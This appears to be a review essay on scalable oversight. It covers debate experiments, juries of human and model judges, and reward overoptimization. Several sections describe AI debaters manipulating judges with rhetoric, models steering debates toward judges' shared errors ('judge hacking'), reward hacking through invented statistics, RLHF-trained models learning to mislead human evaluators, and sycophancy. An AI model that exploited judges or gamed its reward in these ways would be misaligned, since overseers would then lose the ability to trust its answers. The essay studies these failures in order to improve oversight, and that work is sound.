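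A judge who is right 80% of the time may have learned nothing from the debate, because the answers may have been easy to guess. Many studies therefore also measure how often judges are right unaided. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced another common comparison, consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

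Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which annotators who cannot tell true from false reward whatever sounds true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people using a chatbot are in the same position as the judge in consultancy, since they must decide whether to accept one model's answer. But a good chatbot is wrong much less often than a consultant, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that this high error rate probably makes consultancy easy to beat. Debate can do better than consultancy and still leave judges less accurate than they would be without help.

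### Stories that the judge has not read

The early tests used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read the stories and write short arguments for right and wrong answers, each with one to three supporting passages. Then 194 online workers chose between the answers, with only 90 seconds to look at the story. They were more accurate when they saw the selected passages, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

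In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added rebuttals, since a single argument on each side is hardly a debate. They picked the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. These judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and the passages, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and rebuttals. The difference is small enough to be chance.

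In both experiments the judges could search the story themselves and knew from the passages where to look. Michael and colleagues removed this help by hiding the story from their judges, who learned about it only through the debaters. The debaters could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them. The debaters were good, as 12 of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team.

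The judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had a strong reason to supply that evidence, but honest debaters had neglected important evidence in 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong.

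When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, with judges right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new evidence per round as people did. As a consultant, it was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer.

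*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from model debaters on the same kind of question. The strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and a model picked the most persuasive one. Again the judges could not see the story, and software checked the quotations.

| Judges | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
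|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Choosing more persuasive speeches made the model judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. The added persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer, but helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong one. Irving and colleagues had hoped for this result in debates, claiming that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Khan and colleagues caution that their models had already been trained with RLHF, which tends to make models honest, and that deceptive models might behave differently.

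Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations helped the judges. Accuracy fell without them, because a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was true. Model judges did better when debaters could present only quotations than when they could also make arguments. Parrish and colleagues had likewise found that judges benefited from selected passages but not from arguments. In these experiments, debaters seem to have helped mainly by finding the relevant passages.

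### Claims on which judges already have opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 34 people who held mainstream scientific views on the disease and 34 sceptics to judge specific claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources that the judges could not see. The judges answered before and after each session, and the researchers collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

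| Judges | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics. The second figure is not statistically significant. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, but the gap was wider for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate than they had been at the start.

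Mainstream judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions under both debate and consultancy. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, but only 8.6% of debate sessions. Debate's advantage for these judges came from protecting those who were already right, since a consultant arguing for a false answer had nobody to contradict it. Across both groups, judges kept a correct first answer only 49% of the time when a consultant argued against it.

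The team also had GPT-4o judge the claims. It was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as people. When the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of their human participants, and shared these with the debaters too, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. GPT-4o may have met some of these claims in its training data, so these results are weaker evidence that a model can judge claims when it doesn't already know the answer.

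### Judges who can see everything

In the debates described so far, every debater had either read material the judge had not or read the same material more thoroughly. But the supervisor of a very capable AI system may have every relevant document and still be unable to tell whether the system's answer is right.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested both situations, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Debate generally beat consultancy. Compared with judges answering alone, debate's results depended on the task, and it had no consistent advantage where the judge already had all the information. In tests where the debaters or consultants could choose which answer to defend, judges were less likely to reinforce a wrong choice in open debate than in open consultancy.

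In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps weak judges. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether a solver can infer a rule from examples. The judge saw the full problem and a stronger model's solution, and had to say whether the solution was correct. A proposer defended its own solution, and a critic using the same model said whether it agreed and why, so neither had to lie. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued alone.

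The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also read transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
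| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present, tending to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it. Because these two pairs lacked both a better critic and a judge that checked its objections, the experiment can't show which mattered more. The size of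 the gain is also uncertain, since the first pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt for the judge.

The critic's advantage over the judge distinguished the pairs where debate helped from those where it didn't. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two where debate had no effect, so debate doesn't always help when checking is easier than solving.

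Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more bad solutions. In the three successful pairs, judges approved an incorrect solution 7 to 10 percentage points less often when there was a critic. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more important kind of error to prevent in training, because approving a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. On the programming problems, they also tried replacing the critic with a second independent consultant. Judges still did worse than with a critic, so a separate check on the solution helped them more than extra text did.

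Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict, which was the same after the opening statements as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Khan and colleagues had also found that model judges did best after one or two rounds. This is unsurprising when a program fails on a particular input, because the critic can name the input and the judge can work through it without more rounds to narrow down the dispute. A long argument with one hidden error might need many more rounds, but neither experiment tested that.

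### What a debater has to add

Debate may help when a debater knows or notices something that the judge doesn't and can present it in a form that the judge can check, such as a quotation from a story hidden from the judge or an input that makes a program fail. This would explain most of the results, but it is an inference from the studies taken together. Elasky and colleagues do not try to reconcile the earlier studies, which differ in their tasks, rules and judges.

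It also matters how much the judge gets right at the start. Let $a$ be the share of questions that the judge answers correctly before the debate, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the debate corrects, and $m$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy afterwards is

$$a(1-m)+(1-a)\,c,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{c}{m}>\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

A judge who starts at 50% accuracy becomes more accurate if the share of wrong answers the debate corrects ($c$) is larger than the share of right answers it spoils ($m$). At 75%, $c$ must be more than three times $m$, and at 90% more than nine times. For Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges, $c$ was about 43% and $m$ about 13%. If these rates had stayed the same, the debates would have made any group that started above about 76% less accurate. Hiding a story from the judge keeps starting accuracy ($a$) low and gives the honest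 debater good material for corrections, so such experiments favour debate.

Several results look like exceptions, including Parrish and colleagues' finding that arguments didn't help judges even though the writers had read the whole story. The selected passages had already given the judges much of what the writers knew, and in the second experiment the judges were right about three quarters of the time without any arguments. The arguments therefore had few mistakes to correct, and they could mislead the many judges who would otherwise have answered correctly.

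GPT-4 also had access to the whole story in Michael and colleagues' experiment, and judges were no more accurate with its debates than with its consultancies. The debates did inform the judges, who nearly always began close to 50:50 and ended up right 78% of the time. But GPT-4 was bad at lying, which made its consultancies easier to judge than usual.

Debaters can know more than the judge without being given a private document. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave debaters no such document, but human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar technologies still rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The debaters presumably knew enough about the technologies from training.

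The hardest case for the explanation comes from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They had pairs of strong models answer very difficult multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level, and kept 620 on which the two disagreed and one was right. The judges were much weaker models, which answered only 19.6% of these questions correctly unaided. After a debate they were right 49.2% of the time, but the debate had narrowed the choice to two answers, so random guessing between them would have been right half the time. When the experts presented their cases separately, without responding to each other, the judges scored 57.0%. Separate advice beat debate in 8 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set.

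One expert in every debate knew the answer and the judge usually didn't, so an expert's knowledge alone was not enough. This is probably because the judges could not check expert arguments about graduate-level science. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how often the judges tried to check them, but found that a stronger judge made better use of debates. The way questions were selected may also have mattered. One strong model had given the wrong answer to each question on its own, so that answer was probably easy to defend convincingly.

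Jiang and colleagues propose letting the two experts look for the source of their disagreement and change their minds. This raised accuracy to 62.1%. But the experts agreed in nearly every case, and the judge then accepted their answer more than 99% of the time, so the judge contributed very little. Always following the better expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%. The method also depends on the experts trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues assume that they are, but debate was meant to make that assumption unnecessary.

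### Rhetoric in detective stories

A debater may also win by presenting the same case differently, without showing the judge anything new. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how far this can move a verdict. They had models argue over two suspects in each of four detective puzzles, the culprit and the innocent suspect whom readers had blamed most. Both debaters knew the full story and were told not to invent facts. The judges had not read the story.

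For each puzzle, the researchers wrote one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a manipulative technique, making 68 debates in all. The techniques were anchoring (getting the judge to rely too heavily on the first information given), extra length, logical fallacies and jargon. The researchers used each technique equally often to support the true accusation and the false one, so that they could separate its effect from the effect of being right. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

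Manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None of these was statistically significant, because too few people judged each technique, and the experiment gave no evidence that some techniques work better than others.

Two features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be for ordinary rhetoric. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way. They also reused the opponent's speeches from the plain version, so the opponent could not point out fallacies or object to the jargon. But rewarding a model for winning would also encourage it to use whatever sways judges, and it could tailor its speeches to a particular judge, which these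 debaters did not do.

The study had no group that judged without a debate, so it can't show whether debate helped overall, but the accuracy figures are discouraging. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second, an average close to a coin toss. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. However, each puzzle always used the same order, and there were only four puzzles, so the culprits in two of them may have been easier to accuse.

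Judges may have learned so little from debaters who knew the whole story because the researchers had planned each side's evidence in advance, with the same number of reasons for and against each suspect. An honest debater who could choose the evidence might have devoted every speech to the one decisive clue. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, and telling everyone to look for physical evidence might not produce the same accuracy.

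After giving their verdicts, participants also answered questions about bias. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the manipulation may have helped them resist it, or people who had just voted against a debater may have been quicker to call that debater biased. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments separately before deciding, much as legal scholars have proposed checklists for judges in court.

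## Are several judges better than one?

In nearly all of these experiments, a single judge gave each verdict. A developer could instead show the same debate to several people and follow the majority, hoping that the others will outvote anyone who makes a mistake.

The mathematical case for this dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and an odd number $n$ of judges each choose the right one with probability $p$, independently of each other. The majority is then right with probability

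$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ judges are right, and the sum covers every $k$ large enough to form a majority. If $p$ is above one half, a larger jury is more reliable, and $P_n$ approaches 1 as the jury grows. With eleven judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101 such judges it is right 98% of the time. If $p$ is below one half, the majority is less reliable than a single judge, and it gets worse as the jury grows. With eleven judges who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time.

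This result, the Condorcet jury theorem, assumes there is a right answer, so it applies to the checking problem. It doesn't help when judges want different things, as when ten relatives want different wedding toasts.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

The theorem also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which they are not if the same survey misleads a hundred house-buyers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far language models share their errors. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, for instance whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted the most popular answer among 100 people as correct. On the first dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A formula from survey statistics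 converts the average correlation $\bar\phi$ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar\phi}.$$

For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes. Adding more similar judges can never raise the number above $1/\bar\phi$, about 2.6.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Majority if errors were independent |
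|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96% |

Even when all nine models gave the same answer, as they did on 319 of the MNLI questions, that answer was wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to accurate models, closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if the models' errors were independent.

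Some of these errors may be disagreements. Kohli deliberately included many questions that divided the 100 people, so a model could be counted as wrong for siding with a large minority. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two responses.

The number of effective votes describes how much an average varies, but doesn't directly give a majority's accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses a formula that does. In it, each question has its own probability that a judge will answer it correctly, drawn from a beta distribution with average $p$. The higher the correlation, the more the questions divide into ones nearly every judge gets right and ones nearly every judge gets wrong. For juries made up of repeated verdicts from one model, the formula predicted accuracy to within 2 percentage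 points.

By this calculation, the majority vote of the eleven judges, who are each right 60% of the time, is right 62% of the time with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 75% if the judges were independent. An unlimited number of such judges would reach only 63%.

Other studies also found little benefit from juries of models. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) formed every possible three-model jury from the five most accurate of 16 small models. The best jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 items on which a judging model called Jev was confident and wrong. The median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer on 82 of them.

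These comparisons slightly understate the value of juries, because the researchers used an answer key to find the best judge. Developers without a key may not know which judge is best, and a jury at least keeps them from relying on the worst. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), which selects juries to suit the task, also provides some evidence for larger juries. Performance on one summarisation task improved with jury size up to seven or eight judges, then fell slightly.

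People seem to make more varied mistakes than models. Kohli's corresponding estimate for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. However, the right answer was whatever most of those annotators chose, so the test could not detect an error that most of them shared.

### Debates on unfamiliar technology

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists among its open questions whether training would improve from pooling several raters' answers, weighting them by confidence, or letting raters talk before deciding. Carro and colleagues tried all three with debates in a study accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2026.

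The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people follow closely, such as 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

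The analysis covers 507 people. Each first gave an opinion on the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, so that the researchers could recruit roughly equal numbers with true and false beliefs. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. In one of the five conditions, the second question was about a related claim that the debate had not covered. In two others, participants then discussed the debate, either with other people or with two language models.

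| Condition | Right at the start | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The 16.3-point gain in the second row is the only statistically significant change in accuracy in the table. It probably overstates the effect of reading a debate, since that group happened to start well below 50%. Participants in the two discussion conditions also read a debate and answered about the same claim, and they gained 11.0 and 3.8 points before any discussion. With the three groups pooled, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%.

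In the debate-only group, the debate corrected 35% of wrong answers and made 11% of right answers wrong. By the formula in the last section, debates with these rates would lower a group's accuracy if it started above about 77%.

Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, and from 58 to 68 after a debate. Confidence after a debate was at least informative, since 74% of answers given with a confidence of 75 or more were right, compared with 61% of all answers.

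### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested voting by taking people who had read the same debate, sorting them afterwards into 72 groups of three, and counting the answers they had already given. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

The result after the debate is close to what the jury theorem predicts. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would be right 63% of the time by majority. The theorem also helps explain why accuracy rose more for groups than for individuals. Majority voting lowers accuracy when individual judges are right less than half the time and raises it when they are right more than half the time. The debate moved individuals from slightly below half to above it.

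Weighting judgements by confidence was the most accurate method tried with people, but its lead over a simple majority comes from just two of the 72 groups, so a larger experiment could easily put the simple majority ahead.

Voting helped less when most people in a group shared a false belief. Even after the debate, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time in the 36 groups where most members began with the wrong view of the general topic, compared with 83.3% in the other 36 groups.

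When groups of two to four people talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, their accuracy barely changed, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. If discussion makes everyone more confident whether or not they are right, confidence may become a worse guide to whose vote should count. When people held discussions with two models, each arguing for one of the statements, accuracy rose by 2.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

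### Panels of models

Carro and colleagues also tested language models as judges and found that a single judge did not reliably benefit from a debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Three other commercial models showed no significant change, and three small open models became less accurate, one of them significantly. The commercial models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so there were few mistakes for a debate to correct.

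To create judges who would start out wrong, the researchers wrote a true or false general belief into each model's instructions. They then built panels of three or seven in which one belief had a majority of one. The effect of discussion depended on who was on the panel and whether it had to agree:

- Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, a significant loss.
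- Seven copies that could continue to disagree went from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance.
- Seven judges drawn from five different models, with varied personas, improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, a significant gain.

The loss of accuracy under forced consensus came from panels in which most judges had started with the true belief. Their accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 81.9%. During discussion, judges in the minority were more likely to change their answer. In panels of three copies that did not have to agree, 25% of minority judges did so, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges did.

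The minority judges who gave in had often been right. In the same panels of three copies without forced consensus, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer 26% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority switched to the right one only 18% of the time. In mixed panels of seven, these figures were 11% and 28%, so discussion did more good than harm. The mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, so the experiment can't separate their effects. When Laddha and colleagues had three small models criticise each other's verdicts, accuracy fell in every configuration, including one that combined different models.

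Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three under any of the methods. This is weaker evidence against large juries than it seems, because adding judges did not make a correct majority more likely. The researchers fixed the split at two to one in panels of three and four to three in panels of seven, and the majority held the false belief in half the panels. They also did not test voting with mixed panels, where the jury theorem gives the most reason to expect a gain.

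The tasks limit the findings for both people and models. The statements concern single facts rather than long chains of reasoning, and no subject experts checked them. The models were instructed to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so some verdicts may reflect how they balanced the two instructions.

### Steering towards shared errors

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the debaters had to defend whichever statement they were given. A model trained to win debates might learn which subjects or kinds of argument confuse its judge, and steer the debate towards them. Exploiting a judge's errors is called judge hacking. Voudouris (2026), a researcher at the AI Security Institute, argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debate is vulnerable to judge hacking whenever the judge makes systematic errors. Voudouris proposes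 juries of human judges as a partial remedy. Juries help if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but if the jurors share biases, a jury can amplify errors.

The jury theorem shows how this can happen. Suppose people are right 90% of the time on four fifths of questions and 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, which involve misleading statistics. In a test on randomly selected questions, one judge would be right 80% of the time. A jury of eleven, whose members err independently on any given question, would be right 85% of the time, so the developer might choose the jury. But if the debaters learn to turn every dispute into one about statistics, the single judge will be right 40% of the time and the jury only 25%.

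If the jurors had different weaknesses, the debaters would find it harder to confuse most of them at once. If three jurors each err on a tenth of questions, and no two err on the same question, at least two are right every time. If their errors were independent, two or more would be wrong on 2.8% of questions. A debater who could steer the debate to any question might find those, so average accuracy is not enough. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that a jury must withstand the worst claims the debaters can reach, a condition that experiments with assigned statements don't test.

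Several judges may well make the same errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and it makes a jury of like-minded people especially easy to mislead. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues treat biased judgement and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision in *AI alignment is a human problem*. Jurors with different biases may still all lack the expertise to spot the same false claim.

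Another approach is to make the debate tolerate some errors by the judge. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes letting Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, choose up to a small share $\varepsilon$ of all questions on which to overrule the human judge. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives errors on any such set of questions.

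Deciding which questions to count towards the judges' error rate is difficult. Judges may be wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask, but on nearly all of those that trained debaters steer them towards. Developers can identify these questions by running the debates, but they still have to assume a limit on how often the judges get them wrong.

In the comments, a reader objected that Bob could defeat a true claim by Alice if he spent his whole allowance on the few answers relevant to it. The reader also asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the right answers. The reply suggested that, in some cases, larger teams with more expertise and time could supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This would set $\varepsilon$ to roughly the highest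 value at which the system stays useful, which may be well below the judges' actual error rate.

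## What happens when a model is trained to win the judge's approval?

Training makes highly scored answers more common, and some of the highest scores may be the judge's mistakes, so even a judge who badly misjudges only one answer in a hundred may not be reliable enough to train a model with.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, 49% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong but contain an invented statistic that impresses the judge. The judge gives right answers 1 point, plainly wrong answers 0, and answers with an invented statistic 2. As in reward modelling, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

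| | Right answers | Answers with an invented statistic | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 0.52 |
| $\beta=1$ | 71% | 4% | 0.78 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 78% | 12% | 1.01 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 47% | 52% | 1.51 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 0.2% | 99.8% | 2.00 |

At first, right answers mostly replace plainly wrong ones. Then answers with invented statistics replace the right ones, and accuracy falls almost to zero. The judge's average score rises throughout, so a developer who saw only the scores would think the model was still improving.

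Random mistakes do much less damage. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a model judge's score for an answer $y$ into three parts:

$$J(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+B(y)+\epsilon.$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Averaging several of the judge's scores for the same answer reduces $\epsilon$ but not $B$. A bias that adds the same amount to every answer's score is harmless because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, it cannot make true quality fall while the judge's scores rise. The harmful biases are those that depend on something the model can change. Reward hacking occurs when training increases $B$ instead of $r_{\text{true}}$.

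### How far to trust a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human judges would have required an enormous number of labels, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a policy against each one, and used the gold model to measure the policy's true quality.

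They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed the curves

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. The first term in each bracket represents the early gains and the second the growing losses. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for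 up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if a reward model's errors were only independent noise, with both quality and noise normally distributed. If the variance of the noise were half that of true quality, two thirds of any gain in score would be real. True quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. It did fall in their experiments, so they attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but a policy can keep lengthening its answers well past the point where this helps.

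The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the reference model, had the same effect as stopping early in these experiments. At any given distance, the policy's gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting new labels during training should also help. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score.

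Removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. How the curve depends on the amount of data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the size of the dataset but found no explicit law for its effect.

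The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so these curves show only the damage from predicting the labels badly. They leave out the checking problem, in which the labels are wrong because people approved answers that merely look right.

### Wrong answers that people find convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied that second kind of damage in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training. On questions about long passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, with the passage in front of them. On programming problems, ten students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

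The researchers did not try to make the models deceptive. For the reading questions, they used two ordinary reward models. One learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and the other learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available.

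| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading: judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming: two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more accurate, but it made their mistakes harder to spot. In the reading task, a model that had previously contradicted itself now argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented more plausible evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on the three to five tests they each wrote, and the programs passed them all. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones but still made more mistakes.

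When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. People with more time might have caught more of the errors. But developers who test new models by asking people whether they like the answers would have counted all three of these models as improvements.

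### Flattery and rubrics

A model can also gain approval by agreeing with people, which researchers call sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data from Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their beliefs. The paper also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

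*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that optimisation makes flattery more frequent if, before training, it is more common among the answers the reward model scores highest than among the model's answers in general. The invented statistics above spread for the same reason, since they appeared in 1% of all answers but in every answer with the top score. Reward modelling doesn't always increase flattery. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) stresses that the direction of the change depends on the bias in the comparison data.

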